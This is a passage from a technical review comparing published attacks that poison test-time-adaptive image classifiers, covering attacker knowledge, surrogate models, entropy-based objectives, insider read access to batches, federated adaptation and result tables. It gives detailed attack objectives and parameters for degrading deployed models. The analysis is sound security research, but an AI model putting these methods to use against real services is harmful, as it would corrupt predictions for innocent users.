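The table below describes each attacker as its paper does. It includes a weaker attacker that Park and colleagues test in an appendix. It also includes the attacker in *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), who takes part in federated adaptation. In this setting, many devices adapt copies of one shared model and a server combines their changes.

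| Study | Its own label | Weights the attacker has | Adaptation method | Other users' inputs | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | White-box | Current, just before the update | Not needed in the main attack | Readable | Correct labels, for the indiscriminate and stealthy attacks |
| Park and colleagues, main attacker | White-box | Current | Known, with any defence | Readable | Correct labels |
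| Park and colleagues, weaker attacker | Semi-white-box | Released only | Presumably as above | Presumably as above | Presumably as above |
| Cong and colleagues | None in the threat model | None, and architecture unknown | Known | Hidden | Data similar to the training set, except against DUA |
| Su and colleagues | Grey-box | Released only | Not listed | Hidden | Answers to the attacker's own inputs |
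| Nguyen and Nguyen | Grey-box | Released only | Unknown, as are its settings | Hidden | A trigger in the victim's picture |
| Hoang and colleagues | Black-box | None, and architecture unknown | Unknown | Hidden | Answers to the attacker's own inputs, and correct labels for them |
| Iftee and colleagues | Grey-box | Shared model at each round | Known on the attacker's own device | Hidden | A place among the devices |

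These attackers can't be ranked from strong to weak because they rely on different knowledge. Wu and colleagues' attacker has the current weights but doesn't need to know the adaptation method, because the attack acts through the batch statistics. Cong and colleagues' attacker doesn't have the weights but must know the method. An attacker who does damage through the gradient step needs to know what objective the model will minimise.

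Cong and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that the attacker knows the adaptation method. First, developers should publish their methods so that others can check their security, as cryptographers do with ciphers. Second, services may in any case settle on a few of the best public methods. Park and colleagues assume the most knowledge, which they call "excessive but not unattainable".

*Adapting in the Dark* (2026) uses the same three terms to describe how much access the person adapting the model has, rather than how much an attacker has.

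### Attacking without the weights

Cong and colleagues' attacker wants to lower the model's accuracy in general. They never see the model's weights, architecture, gradients or even its answers, and cannot control when their inputs arrive relative to other people's. They can submit pictures, and may collect data resembling the training set. The attack has three steps:

1. Train a surrogate model on the similar data, with no help from the real service.
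2. Use the surrogate to alter ordinary pictures in a way that suits the adaptation method.
3. Submit the altered pictures and rely on their effect carrying over to the real model.

The real models were 18-layer and 50-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Cong and colleagues trained the main surrogates on 70,000 ImageNet pictures shrunk to CIFAR size, so the surrogate and the real model shared no training pictures. When attacking TENT and RPL, they also used a different kind of network, with 11 layers, as the surrogate. While searching for an alteration, they resized the picture at random about half the time, which helps keep the alteration from depending too closely on the surrogate.

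**TTT** learns from each picture by predicting how far it has been rotated, so the attacker makes the rotation hard to recognise. They go through the picture's four orientations three times, adding noise at each one to increase the surrogate's error on the rotation task. When the service trains its feature extractor on this misleading task, it also gets worse at classifying pictures.

**DUA** adapts only by blending each picture's statistics into its stored averages. It minimises no loss, so there is no gradient to exploit and the attacker needs no surrogate. The attacker adds random Gaussian noise to a picture, with a default standard deviation of about 29 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

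**TENT** lowers the entropy of its predictions, so the attacker looks for pictures on which the surrogate is as undecided as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; H\big(f_s(x+\delta)\big) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \tfrac{32}{255}$$

Here $f_s$ is the surrogate, $H$ is the entropy of its prediction and $\delta$ is the change to the picture. The search takes 200 steps and does not need the correct label. When the service then updates its model to make a more confident prediction on such a picture, little in the update favours the right class.

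**RPL** can be attacked with the same pictures. If $p$ is the probability of the model's most likely class, its loss for one picture is

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

with $q = 0.8$ in these experiments. An undecided prediction has a low $p$ and so a high loss. But the loss grows less than TENT's does. For a prediction spread evenly over ten classes, TENT's loss is about 2.30 and RPL's about 1.05.

Cong and colleagues attribute RPL's greater resistance to the attack to this narrower range. After 40 malicious batches, the accuracy of an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network on foggy pictures fell by 12.5 percentage points with TENT and by 7.7 with RPL. The size of the loss can't be the full explanation, because the gradient moves the weights, and the gradient of the entropy is zero when every class gets the same probability, which is where entropy is highest. RPL also gained less than TENT from benign inputs,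 so it may simply adapt less.

### Ten noisy pictures

The paper's abstract reports that ten malicious inputs cut a model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. The model was a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, adapting with DUA and tested on uncorrupted pictures. The introduction attributes an equal drop of 34.37 points to a TTT model, but the plots show it under DUA, and 76.20% is the accuracy of the ordinary 50-layer network before it adapts.

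The attacker in this test needed to know little about the model, since the malicious inputs were pictures with random noise. Gaussian noise is also one of the standard corruptions in the benchmarks, so a user with a poor camera might send something similar by accident. Cong and colleagues tested benign pictures whose corruption differed from the corruption in the evaluation pictures. These sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, whereas malicious pictures consistently lowered it the most.

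The timing favoured the attacker, however, because DUA's updates shrink as pictures arrive. Ten pictures replace more than half of a new model's stored averages, but ten that arrive after 500 benign pictures would replace only about 5%. The result shows what can happen to a newly deployed model, but under the threat model the attacker can't assume the model is new.

TTT stayed vulnerable for longer. Fifty malicious pictures cut an 18-layer network's accuracy on glass-blurred CIFAR-10 pictures to 30.9%, compared with 61.9% for the frozen network. When the model adapted to 5,000 benign pictures before the attack, its accuracy rose by 8.5 points, but 100 malicious pictures then lowered it by 22.6 points. TTT takes steps of the same size however long it has been running, so early benign traffic gives it less protection.

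Damaging TENT and RPL took far more pictures, with 40 malicious batches of 200 each, or 8,000 in total. Ten pictures against a new DUA model caused losses of the same order as thousands against TENT, so a count of inputs is informative only when the adaptation method is also given.

In a more realistic test, Cong and colleagues mixed malicious and benign inputs at random. When 50 of 100 inputs were malicious, a TTT model's accuracy on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images was 88.5%, compared with 93.4% when none were. When one in five inputs to TENT was malicious, accuracy fell by between 2.9 and 11.6 points, depending on the corruption. These losses are much smaller than the one in the abstract, but the attacker still knew neither the weights nor the architecture.

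### Attacking with only the model's answers

The attacker in Hoang and colleagues' work does not need to know the adaptation method but must see the model's answers. The attacker causes collapse by resubmitting the victim-class pictures that the model gets wrong, which requires no surrogate model.

Hoang and colleagues trace the weakness to augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of each picture. Many recent adaptation methods flip, rotate, recolour or blur a picture and train the model to give every copy the same label. This usually helps, because such changes don't alter what the picture shows. But if the model has mistaken a truck for a car, it learns to call all the copies cars too.

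A misclassified picture often lies close to the boundary between two classes, and some of its altered copies land further inside the victim class's region. When the model trains on these copies with the wrong label, the boundary moves into that region, and the model misclassifies more pictures of the victim class. The attacker finds those pictures by checking the model's answers and submits them again, which moves the boundary further.

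They tested this explanation on a simulated classifier for two overlapping groups of points on a line, using a little random noise added to each point as the augmentation. Over 120 updates, the classifier collapsed only when it used augmentation and the attacker kept resubmitting the classifier's mistakes. Resubmission alone shifted the boundary but did not cause total collapse.

Experiments on CIFAR-10-C were broadly consistent with this. With a simple adaptation method, the attack did more damage when augmentation was stronger, and little damage when the loss used no altered copies. Many methods keep two versions of the model, a student that takes gradient steps and a teacher whose weights are a slow average of the student's. The attack did more damage when the labels came from the student than when they came from the teacher. Slower updates reduced the damage but did not remove it.

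The results for full adaptation methods are less consistent. The table shows how many percentage points the attack added to the error rate, averaged over all classes and ten victim classes. Of the seven methods, only EATA trains without altered copies.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoTTA | 13.8 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| PeTTA | 13.2 | 9.8 | 7.4 |
| TRIBE | 9.7 | 20.8 | 2.4 |
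| ROID | 8.8 | 18.4 | 4.8 |
| RMT | 6.3 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| EATA | 5.4 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| CoTTA | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Augmentation seems to make the attack more damaging without being strictly necessary. Hoang and colleagues conclude that the attack can succeed only against methods that use augmentation, but it raised the error rate of EATA, which does not use it, from 29.3% to 42.5% on CIFAR-100-C. CoTTA does use augmentation and was hardly affected, which Hoang and colleagues attribute to its use of the teacher's labels.

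The damage on CIFAR-100-C also reached well beyond the victim class, which can account for at most one point of TRIBE's rise of more than 20. Part of the rest may come from the attacker trying to fill whole batches with pictures from one class, since such batches can disrupt an adapting model even if it labels them correctly. A comparison with correctly labelled pictures from the same class would show how much the resubmitted mistakes contribute.

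An attacker wouldn't need to match the experimental conditions closely. The main tests used pictures with impulse noise, but the attack worked similarly with snow, motion blur, JPEG compression and contrast changes, and with batch sizes from 8 to 256. The attacker needs enough labelled pictures to find the model's mistakes, or must check its answers by hand. An attacker who doesn't know the method can't predict whether the attack will work, but can see whether it is working by tracking the error rate on their own pictures.

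### When papers label each other's attackers

Hoang and colleagues describe their attack as the first black-box attack on adapting models and classify Cong and colleagues' attack as white-box. Su and colleagues call Cong and colleagues' attack grey-box, as do Nguyen and Nguyen. Neither label fits it well, because Cong and colleagues' attacker has neither the model's architecture nor its initial weights, while even Su and colleagues' grey-box attacker has both.

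Hoang and colleagues label Cong and colleagues' attack white-box on the grounds that it uses the original model as its surrogate. Cong and colleagues say the attacker trains a separate surrogate with no information from the real model. Hoang and colleagues also say the attack requires access to other users' inputs and aims to make the model confuse one class with another. Cong and colleagues assume no such access, and their goal is a general loss of accuracy.

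The claim to be first can still hold under Hoang and colleagues' definition, which forbids any knowledge of the adaptation algorithm, because Cong and colleagues' attacker usually needs that knowledge. But Cong and colleagues' attacker doesn't see the model's answers, which Hoang and colleagues' attacker needs, so neither attacker has strictly less information than the other.

Other descriptions also differ from the original papers. Hoang and colleagues say that the Distribution Invading Attack intercepts and alters other users' inputs, but Wu and colleagues give their attacker read-only access. Su and colleagues call Cong and colleagues' attack "offline", which fits some of the experiments but not those in which malicious and benign inputs arrived together.

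Even a single paper can use a label in two ways. Su and colleagues' review of earlier research uses "grey-box" for attacks in which the attacker has no access to the model and estimates gradients through many queries. Most security researchers would call those attacks black-box. The labels are a poor basis for comparing success rates unless the reader also checks what each attacker knows.

### How much the current weights help

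Park and colleagues measured how much less often a targeted attack succeeds when the attacker has only the released weights. They prepared malicious inputs on the initial model while the service went on adapting with TENT. The attack succeeded in 53.7% of trials, compared with 72.4% for an attacker who had the current weights. That difference of almost 19 percentage points is substantial, although they describe the two attacks as comparably harmful.

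The drop in attack success probably comes from many missed updates accumulating. When Wu and colleagues left a single gradient step out of their calculations, success rates changed by at most about 2.5 points, but an attacker working from the released weights has missed every step since deployment. That attacker would presumably do even worse against a service that had been adapting for months, unless it periodically reset its weights.

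Iftee and colleagues found a much smaller difference in federated adaptation. In each round, the server sends the shared weights $\theta^t$ to a group of devices. Each device adapts them to its own inputs and returns the change, $\Delta\theta_i$. The server averages the changes, counting devices with more data more heavily, and adds the result to the shared weights. A malicious device can therefore harm the others even if its inputs never share a batch with theirs.

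The attacker sees the shared model but not the other devices' inputs or changes. To predict the next shared model, they average its recent changes and subtract their own estimated contribution, which leaves an estimate $\widehat{\Delta}_{\text{others}}$ of what everyone else will contribute. The prediction is then

$$\hat\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta\big(\widehat{\Delta}_{\text{others}} + \Delta\theta_a\big)$$

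where $\Delta\theta_a$ is the change the attacker plans to send and $\eta$ is the server's scaling factor. The attacker designs malicious inputs against this predicted model. When the real one arrives, they compare its answers with the prediction's and correct the estimate.

In the main experiments, ten devices adapted with TENT or CoTTA to the most severe corruptions. Five were malicious and altered half of each of their batches, so a quarter of all inputs were malicious. This attack is much stronger than the one in the threat model, where the attacker controls one device. With TENT and ordinary averaging, accuracy on the benign devices fell from 81.2% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 68.1% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100-C. About one point of the CIFAR-100-C drop comes from which devices are included in the accuracy average, since frozen models show a similar difference. When the devices adapted without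 sharing, the benign ones lost almost no accuracy.

Iftee and colleagues then ran eight attack losses on both benchmarks, once with direct access to the model's parameters (white-box) and once with a surrogate. White-box attacks led to lower overall accuracy in 11 of the 16 comparisons, by at most 0.62 points. Surrogate attacks did more damage in the other five, by as much as 2.44 points with Cong and colleagues' loss on CIFAR-10-C. Iftee and colleagues nevertheless report that white-box attacks did more damage throughout. One of their overall figures doesn't match the two results it should average, apparently because of a misprint, so small differences deserve little weight.

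This is only weak evidence that the current weights don't matter. The grey-box attacker receives a fresh copy of the shared model whenever their device takes part in a training round, and has to guess only the next round's changes. A customer of a cloud service gets no such copy. The federated attacker is close to white-box in Wu and colleagues' terms, and the comparison mostly tests how well the attacker can predict one round ahead.

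The attackers' goals also differ. Park and colleagues' attacker needs one particular picture to receive one particular label, so a small error in the weights can make the attack miss. Iftee and colleagues' attacker gains from any mistake on any benign device, so errors in the weights matter less. Neither experiment varies the goal and the age of the weights separately, so we can't tell which accounts for the difference. An attacker can also keep a copy of the model current by updating it with the service's answers, as Su and colleagues do.

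## What does an insider gain by reading other users' inputs?

An attacker who has the current weights can work out how the model would respond to any batch, but has to guess what the next batch will contain. An insider who can also read the benign inputs, like the one Wu and colleagues assume, can copy the waiting inputs, run them through a copy of the model together with trial malicious inputs, and submit the malicious inputs that have the desired effect.

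An insider who can read the other inputs in a batch can calculate which extra input would make an adapting model get a particular answer wrong. Reading other users' data can therefore lead to wrong answers as well as a breach of confidentiality, which is normally the only harm.

### A worked example

For example, a model could take single numbers instead of pictures. It subtracts the batch mean from each number, then outputs "high" if the result is positive and "low" otherwise. If four users send 1, 2, 4 and 5, the mean is 3, so the model labels 1 and 2 "low" and 4 and 5 "high".

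Now an attacker adds a fifth number, $m$. The mean becomes $(12+m)/5$, and the model calls a number $x$ high only if

$$x > \frac{12+m}{5}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad m < 5x - 12$$

This gives each user's number its own threshold: 13 for the user who sent 5, 8 for 4, −2 for 2, and −7 for 1. Suppose the attacker targets the 4 and wants the model to call it low.

| Attacker's number | Answers that change | Objective achieved |
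|---|---|---|
| Below −7 | 1 and 2 become high | Indiscriminate |
| From −7 to just under −2 | 2 becomes high | None, because the target keeps its answer |
| From −2 to just under 8 | None | None |
| From 8 to just under 13 | 4 becomes low | Targeted and stealthy |
| 13 or more | 4 and 5 become low | Targeted but not stealthy, or indiscriminate |

An indiscriminate attacker can cause at most two errors here, because a single number can't both raise and lower the mean. A stealthy attacker has to keep its number between 8 and 13, and must know the other inputs in the batch to find that range.

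Suppose instead that the attacker can't see the batch and sends 10, which would have worked for the users above. If the users send 0, 1, 4 and 4.5, the mean with the attacker's number is 3.9. The model still labels the target, 4, as high, so the attack fails. If they send 1, 3, 4 and 4.2, the mean is 4.44. The model now labels the target as low, but also 4.2, which it would otherwise have labeled as high.

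An insider could have changed only the target in both cases, with a number between 10.5 and 13 for the first batch, or between 7.8 and 8.8 for the second. No single number works for both. In general, if $S$ is the total of the four benign numbers, $x^*$ is the target and $x^+$ is the next number above it, the stealthy range is

$$5x^* - S \;\le\; m \;<\; 5x^+ - S$$

This range is five times as wide as the gap between the target and the next number, so the attacker has to be more precise when another user's input is closer to the target.

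### Precision and force

An outsider can sometimes succeed by sending an extreme number instead of a carefully chosen one. Sending 1,000 would make the model call the target low in all three batches, but it would also make the model call every other high number low. Reading the batch therefore doesn't help a crude targeted attack in this example, but it greatly helps a stealthy one. It can also help an indiscriminate attacker choose between a very large number and a very negative one. If the users send 1, 5, 6 and 7, a very large number causes three errors, while a very negative one causes only one.

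Extreme inputs probably work less well against a real classifier. Pixel values have limits, so an attacker can't send the equivalent of 1,000. Also, a targeted attacker usually wants a particular label out of as many as 1,000, and a large shift in the batch statistics may change the target's label without changing it to the chosen one. Precision is therefore likely to matter for ordinary targeted attacks as well as stealthy ones.

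The benefit of reading the batch can be written as an inequality. Let $L(A,B)$ be the attacker's loss when the malicious inputs are $A$ and the benign inputs are $B$. An insider chooses $A$ after seeing $B$, while an outsider has to choose one $A$ for all the batches that might arrive:

$$\mathbb{E}_B\Big[\min_A L(A,B)\Big] \;\le\; \min_A\, \mathbb{E}_B\big[L(A,B)\big]$$

The difference between the two sides is the value of read access. It is zero if the same malicious inputs are best for every batch, and it is never negative if both attackers search equally well. If the three batches in the example are equally likely and the attacker wants to change only the target's answer, an insider succeeds every time, while an outsider succeeds at most two times in three, for instance by sending 11.

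In the example, an attacker who knows only the total and the target can change the target's answer, and one who also knows the next number up can avoid side effects. A deep network is harder to summarise, because averages recorded from an unattacked batch would become less accurate as the attack took effect in successive layers. An attacker who has the pictures can recalculate everything at each step.

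### Read access and write access

In Wu and colleagues' algorithm for the Distribution Invading Attack, the benign inputs enter the batch unchanged, and the attack succeeds or fails according to the model's answers for them. Hoang and colleagues misread this threat model when they describe the attack as altering other users' pictures.

The misreading may come from how researchers set up the experiments. They alter some of the pictures in a test batch, which looks like tampering with pictures that were already there. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* even calls the altered pictures "compromised samples", which could mean either that the attacker submitted them or that the attacker tampered with someone else's. Either way, the attacker doesn't alter the benign pictures used to measure the damage.

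An attacker who could change other users' inputs would have little need for the model to adapt. In the example, they could change the target from 4 to 2, and even a frozen model with a fixed mean of 3 would then classify it as low. This is ordinary evasion, and a service could detect it by checking that each input arrives exactly as the user sent it. That check would not detect an insider who only reads inputs, because every input in the batch, including the malicious ones, arrives as its sender submitted it.

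Many organisations also restrict write access to data more tightly than read access. An insider with only read access and an ordinary customer account can use the attack to change other people's results to a limited extent.

### Inputs without labels

An insider can see other users' pictures without knowing their correct labels, which the indiscriminate and stealthy losses need. Wu and colleagues list the labels as an input to their attack algorithm, but their threat model doesn't mention them, and the main text doesn't explain how the attacker gets them. Park and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker knows the labels.

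The ordinary targeted version of the Distribution Invading Attack doesn't use the true labels of test inputs, so the objection in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* that the attack assumes access to all of these labels applies only to its other two objectives.

The worked example shows how labels can help. Suppose the correct answer for 2 is "high", so the model is already wrong about it. Sending a number above 13 makes the model wrong about 4 and 5 as well, for a total of three errors. Sending a number below −7 makes it wrong about 1 but right about 2, which leaves one error. An attacker who didn't know the correct answers would consider the two choices equally good, since each changes two of the model's answers.

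The label-free paper argues that an insider would see the model's predictions but not the true labels. It tests how much this matters by comparing three indiscriminate attacks: Wu and colleagues' attack with correct labels, the same attack with the model's own predictions as labels, and a new attack that uses no correct labels. In all three, the attacker could read the batch and altered 40 of its 200 pictures by at most 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The table shows error rates on benign inputs under test-time batch normalisation.

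| Benchmark | No attack | Correct labels | Model's predictions as labels | New label-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20.0% | 34.1% | 21.0% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.4% | 64.2% | 52.2% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 43.8% | 51.5% | 46.3% | 51.1% |

The original attack did little damage when it used the model's predictions as labels. The paper attributes this to errors in those predictions, but that is probably not the full explanation on CIFAR-10-C, where about 80% of them were correct. With correct labels, the attack overturned at least 18% of the model's correct answers. If the attack with predicted labels had overturned 18% of both correct and wrong answers, the error rate would have risen by more than 10 points, even if every overturned wrong answer had become correct. It rose by only one point. Wrong predictions tend to be less confident and so easier to overturn, which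 explains some of the gap. The attack may also have updated its labels during the search. A changed prediction would then have become the new label, and the next step would have pushed the prediction back.

The new attack measures damage through the network's internal features. Let $h(x)$ be the last-layer features of a benign picture before the model adapts, and $h'(x)$ its features afterwards. Let $\mu_{\hat c}$ be the average features of the pictures with the same predicted label, $\mu$ the average for the batch, $\hat p(x)$ the probability of the predicted label, and $d$ a measure of distance. The attacker tries to maximise

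$$\sum_{x\in B}\Big[\,d\big(h(x),\mu_{\hat c}\big) \;-\; d\big(h(x),\mu\big) \;+\; \hat p(x)\,d\big(h(x),h'(x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term pushes each picture away from the centre of its predicted class. The second pulls all the pictures towards a common centre, which makes the classes harder to tell apart. The third moves each picture's features as far as possible from where they were, especially when the model was confident.

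The third term accounts for most of the attack's effect. Used alone on CIFAR-10-C, it raised the error rate to 34.3%, about the same as the original attack with correct labels. The first term alone gave 21.2% and the second 23.2%. This fits the good results on ImageNet-C, where the first term can contribute little because, with 160 benign pictures and 1,000 classes, many predicted classes contain only one picture, so the class average is that picture itself.

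The new attack also did more damage than the labelled one on CIFAR-10-C for every number of malicious inputs tested. With 10 malicious inputs in a batch of 200, the error rate was 25.1% under the new attack and 23.3% under the labelled one. With 80, the rates were 49.8% and 45.3%. An indiscriminate attacker who can read the batch therefore needs correct labels much less than the original loss suggests. The attacker still needs the benign pictures, because every term in the new loss depends on them.

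A stealthy attacker can more easily do without labels by using a stealth loss like Nguyen and Nguyen's. An insider with a copy of the model could apply that loss to the other users' actual pictures instead of to stand-ins.

### Who could have this access?

In an earlier version of their paper, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may have trouble learning the full contents of the batch, for example because some users keep their uploads secret. The published version adds experiments in which the attacker lacks this knowledge. The threat models in this paper and the label-free paper cite no real incident in which someone read a batch in order to attack it, so whether such an attacker is realistic depends largely on how a service divides up permissions.

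Su and colleagues object that cloud customers normally can't see each other's queries. This is a strong argument against assuming that an ordinary customer has this access, but it doesn't rule out an employee, a supplier or an intruder. The table lists some plausible candidates. These are inferences about typical services, and the details would differ between services.

| Position | Could they see inputs before processing? | What they might lack |
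|---|---|---|
| Engineer who runs the service | Probably | Little, but they may have simpler ways to change answers |
| Intruder in a system that stores or resizes uploads | Probably | The model's weights |
| Contractor who reviews logs | Usually only afterwards | The weights, and enough time |
| Contractor who labels past inputs | Only afterwards | The weights, and enough time |
| Customer who exploits a leak between accounts | Depends on the leak | The weights, and a view of the whole batch |

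An engineer who can edit the model or its answers doesn't need to craft malicious pictures, unless the edit would leave a record and an ordinary upload would not. The attack is more useful to an insider who can read inputs but can't change the model or its answers. That person could pass what they see to an outside customer, who would submit the malicious inputs. The label-free paper describes a similar arrangement, in which an insider supplies the model's weights to the attacker.

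Someone who can read the inputs may not have the current weights, because a service can store the two in different places and grant access to them separately. The label-free paper also tests attackers who have only the released weights. When the attacker used these instead of the current weights, TENT's error rate under the new attack fell from 38.0% to 36.0% on CIFAR-10-C, from 62.2% to 60.0% on CIFAR-100-C and from 50.6% to 48.6% on ImageNet-C. The increase in error caused by the attack was therefore between a tenth and a quarter smaller.

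Outdated weights can't explain every such drop, because the error rate also fell by almost three points on CIFAR-10-C under plain test-time batch normalisation, where the released and current weights are the same. Even so, an insider who can read inputs but not the current weights appears to keep most of an indiscriminate attack's effect. A targeted attack may lose more of its effect, as it did in Park and colleagues' test with released weights.

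### Reading the batch in time

The attacker has to see the benign inputs, finish the search and submit the malicious inputs before the service processes the batch. An attacker who gets the logs an hour later can learn what users tend to send, but it is too late to tailor an attack to that batch.

In Wu and colleagues' setting, the model adapts and makes its predictions as soon as a batch arrives. On the same hardware, their 500-step attack would take roughly 500 times as long as the service needs to process the batch, or longer. If the service took a tenth of a second, the attacker would need about 50 seconds. Park and colleagues use 100 steps, which would reduce this to about 10 seconds, and faster hardware would reduce it further. In these experiments, however, the service doesn't process the batch until the attacker has finished.

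The attacker also needs places in the batch. Suppose a service processes inputs as soon as it has 200. An attacker who wants to see 190 benign inputs before submitting 10 malicious ones has to finish the search before other users fill the remaining places, which could take them a fraction of a second on a busy service.

The attack is more plausible when a system stores inputs before processing them. For example, a company might collect its users' pictures during the day and classify them overnight. An insider could read them in the evening, run the search for an hour and upload the malicious pictures before classification starts. If the company split the pictures into several batches, the insider would also need to know how it split them.

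A long wait also makes it easier to get correct labels. Labelling 200 pictures by hand at five seconds each takes about 17 minutes, which is feasible before an overnight job but not while a live service is filling a batch. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would probably make the work slower and less accurate. The lack of labels, which the label-free paper calls an inherent constraint of test-time adaptation, applies mainly to the service, because it has to handle every batch, while an attacker may need to label only one.

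An attacker may also have to choose their input after seeing only part of the batch. In the worked example, suppose they have seen 1, 2 and 4 and must choose a number before the last user's input, $z$, arrives. If they expect $z$ to be 5, they might choose 10 again. The model will then label the target's number low as long as $z$ is at least 3, and the last user's answer will stay the same as long as $z$ is above 4.25. If $z$ is 2, the attack fails. If $z$ is 4, the model labels the last user's number low as well. Seeing most of a batch can therefore be enough to change the target's answer, but avoiding changes to other users' answers may depend on the inputs the attacker hasn't seen.

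## How strong are the attacks when insider access is taken away?

An ordinary customer of an adapting service can't read the batch of inputs waiting to be processed or download the current weights. Su and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstate the risk because they assume the attacker has this access. They designed attacks that don't need it and reran older attacks without it. On CIFAR-10-C, the older Distribution Invading Attack then raised the average error rate only from 18.3% to 20.1%, while their own attacks raised it to about 36%.

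They conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than people had believed, but also that their attack exposes significant risks. Both can be true because the damage depends heavily on the adaptation method.

### What the outsider keeps

Su and colleagues set three main criteria for a realistic attack. The attacker has the released weights but not the current ones, sees only their own inputs and the service's answers to them, and acts while the service is adapting to other users.

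The attacker still controls half of all inputs and has a generous limit on pixel changes in the main experiments. It is reasonable to assume that they know the correct labels of their own pictures. It is less certain that they would receive the model's full set of probabilities for each picture, since a service might return only the most likely label.

### Replacing the current weights

The Distribution Invading Attack minimises a loss on the benign inputs in the batch, using the current weights. Su and colleagues replace the weights first. Their attacker starts with a surrogate identical to the released model and updates it after each malicious batch. If $p(x)$ is the service's set of probabilities for a malicious input $x$ and $\hat p(x)$ is the surrogate's, the attacker takes ten gradient steps to reduce

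$$L_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{2|A|}\sum_{x\in A}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,\hat p(x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the formula includes both directions, but leaving one out changed the error rates under attack by little more than one percentage point.

The surrogate is always one step behind, since the attacker prepares each malicious batch with a surrogate that reflects answers to the previous one.

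### Replacing the benign inputs

The attacker could replace the benign inputs $B$ with their own clean pictures, $C$, and look for malicious inputs that cause errors on $C$. Su and colleagues reject this for two reasons. When the malicious inputs share a batch with $C$, the search can succeed by distorting that batch's statistics, which has little effect on benign inputs in another batch. The clean pictures also use up half of the attacker's query budget.

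They therefore measure the attack loss on the malicious inputs themselves. This leaves a gap, because the attacker wants errors on other people's pictures. To bridge it, they add a penalty that keeps each malicious picture's internal features close to those of the clean picture it came from. At each chosen layer $l$, the attacker calculates the mean and covariance of the clean picture's features across positions, $\mu_l$ and $\Sigma_l$, and the same quantities for the malicious version, $\tilde\mu_l$ and $\tilde\Sigma_l$. The complete problem is

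$$\min_A \max_{\lambda}\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}\Big[L_{\text{attack}}(x;\hat\theta_t) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\lambda_l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_l,\Sigma_l)\,\|\,\mathcal N(\tilde\mu_l,\tilde\Sigma_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat\theta_t$ is the surrogate's weights, $N$ is the number of layers and $\mathcal N$ is a normal distribution. Each weight $\lambda_l$ starts at zero and grows for as long as the features differ, so the penalty becomes stricter during the search.

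Su and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing from learning theory that the attack loss should be about the same on malicious and benign inputs if both have the same feature distribution. This can't be literally true before the model adapts, because the model gets most benign pictures right and the malicious ones wrong. But the penalty applies only to intermediate layers, so the final predictions can still differ. Once the model has learned wrong answers for pictures that look ordinary in those layers, it may give wrong answers to benign pictures with similar features. The theory makes this plausible, but the main evidence for it comes from the experiments.

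### High-entropy and low-entropy objectives

The attack loss takes one of two forms. The high-entropy version makes the model undecided among all the wrong classes. For a picture with correct label $y$ and $K$ classes, the target probabilities are

$$q_k = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } k=y\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{K-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the loss is the cross-entropy between these targets and the surrogate's prediction. Cong and colleagues' entropy attack also aims for an undecided prediction, but leaves some probability on the correct class. With almost none left there, a method like TENT can become more confident only by favouring a wrong class.

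An operator can weaken this attack by skipping uncertain inputs, as EATA does. The low-entropy version instead makes the model confident in one wrong class. If the attacker always chose the easiest wrong class, many malicious inputs might get the same label, and methods that give less weight to over-represented classes would largely ignore them. Su and colleagues therefore pair each class with a different wrong one. To choose pairs that are likely to be confused, they keep a running average of the surrogate's probabilities for each true class. Cats might be paired with dogs, for example, and trucks with cars.

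### How the damage varies

The main tests used the highest corruption severity and let the model adapt continuously as the corruption changed. The table shows error rates on benign CIFAR-10-C images when the malicious batches were evenly spaced. Of the two methods not yet described, TTAC aligns the features of incoming images with those of the training data, and SAR filters out unreliable inputs and looks for weights at which small changes do little harm.

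| Adaptation method | No attack | Restricted Distribution Invading Attack | High-entropy attack | Low-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 21.9% | 72.4% | 52.0% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 18.6% | 18.7% | 34.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 24.6% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 17.0% | 19.1% |
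| Average | 18.3% | 20.1% | 36.3% | 35.6% |

The damage depended heavily on the adaptation method. The high-entropy attack raised the error rate by 18 points on average, but by only about 4 points if we leave out TENT and RPL, which learn from every input without filtering. CoTTA and ROID barely changed under any attack. Both keep a slowly changing average of their weights, which Su and colleagues link to their resistance.

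A frozen model had an error rate of 43.8%, so users of an attacked TENT or RPL model would have been better off without adaptation. Users of TTAC, SAR, CoTTA and ROID still benefited from it.

The pattern on CIFAR-100-C was similar. The high-entropy attack raised RPL's error rate from 47.1% to 91.7% and SAR's from 31.6% to 56.1%, but neither new attack raised CoTTA's by as much as one point. TENT's error rate reached 92.1%, but it was already 60.3% without an attack, worse than the frozen model's 46.2%. One older attack, which makes the malicious inputs harder to classify, lowered TENT's error rate to 42.4%.

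On ImageNet-C the new attacks had less of an advantage. Across four adaptation methods, the high-entropy attack raised the average error rate from 60.3% to 68.0%, and the low-entropy attack raised it to 64.0%. Cong and colleagues' entropy attack, which Su and colleagues adapted to their setting, raised it to 65.7%. Every attacked model still made fewer errors than the frozen model, which had an error rate of 82.1%.

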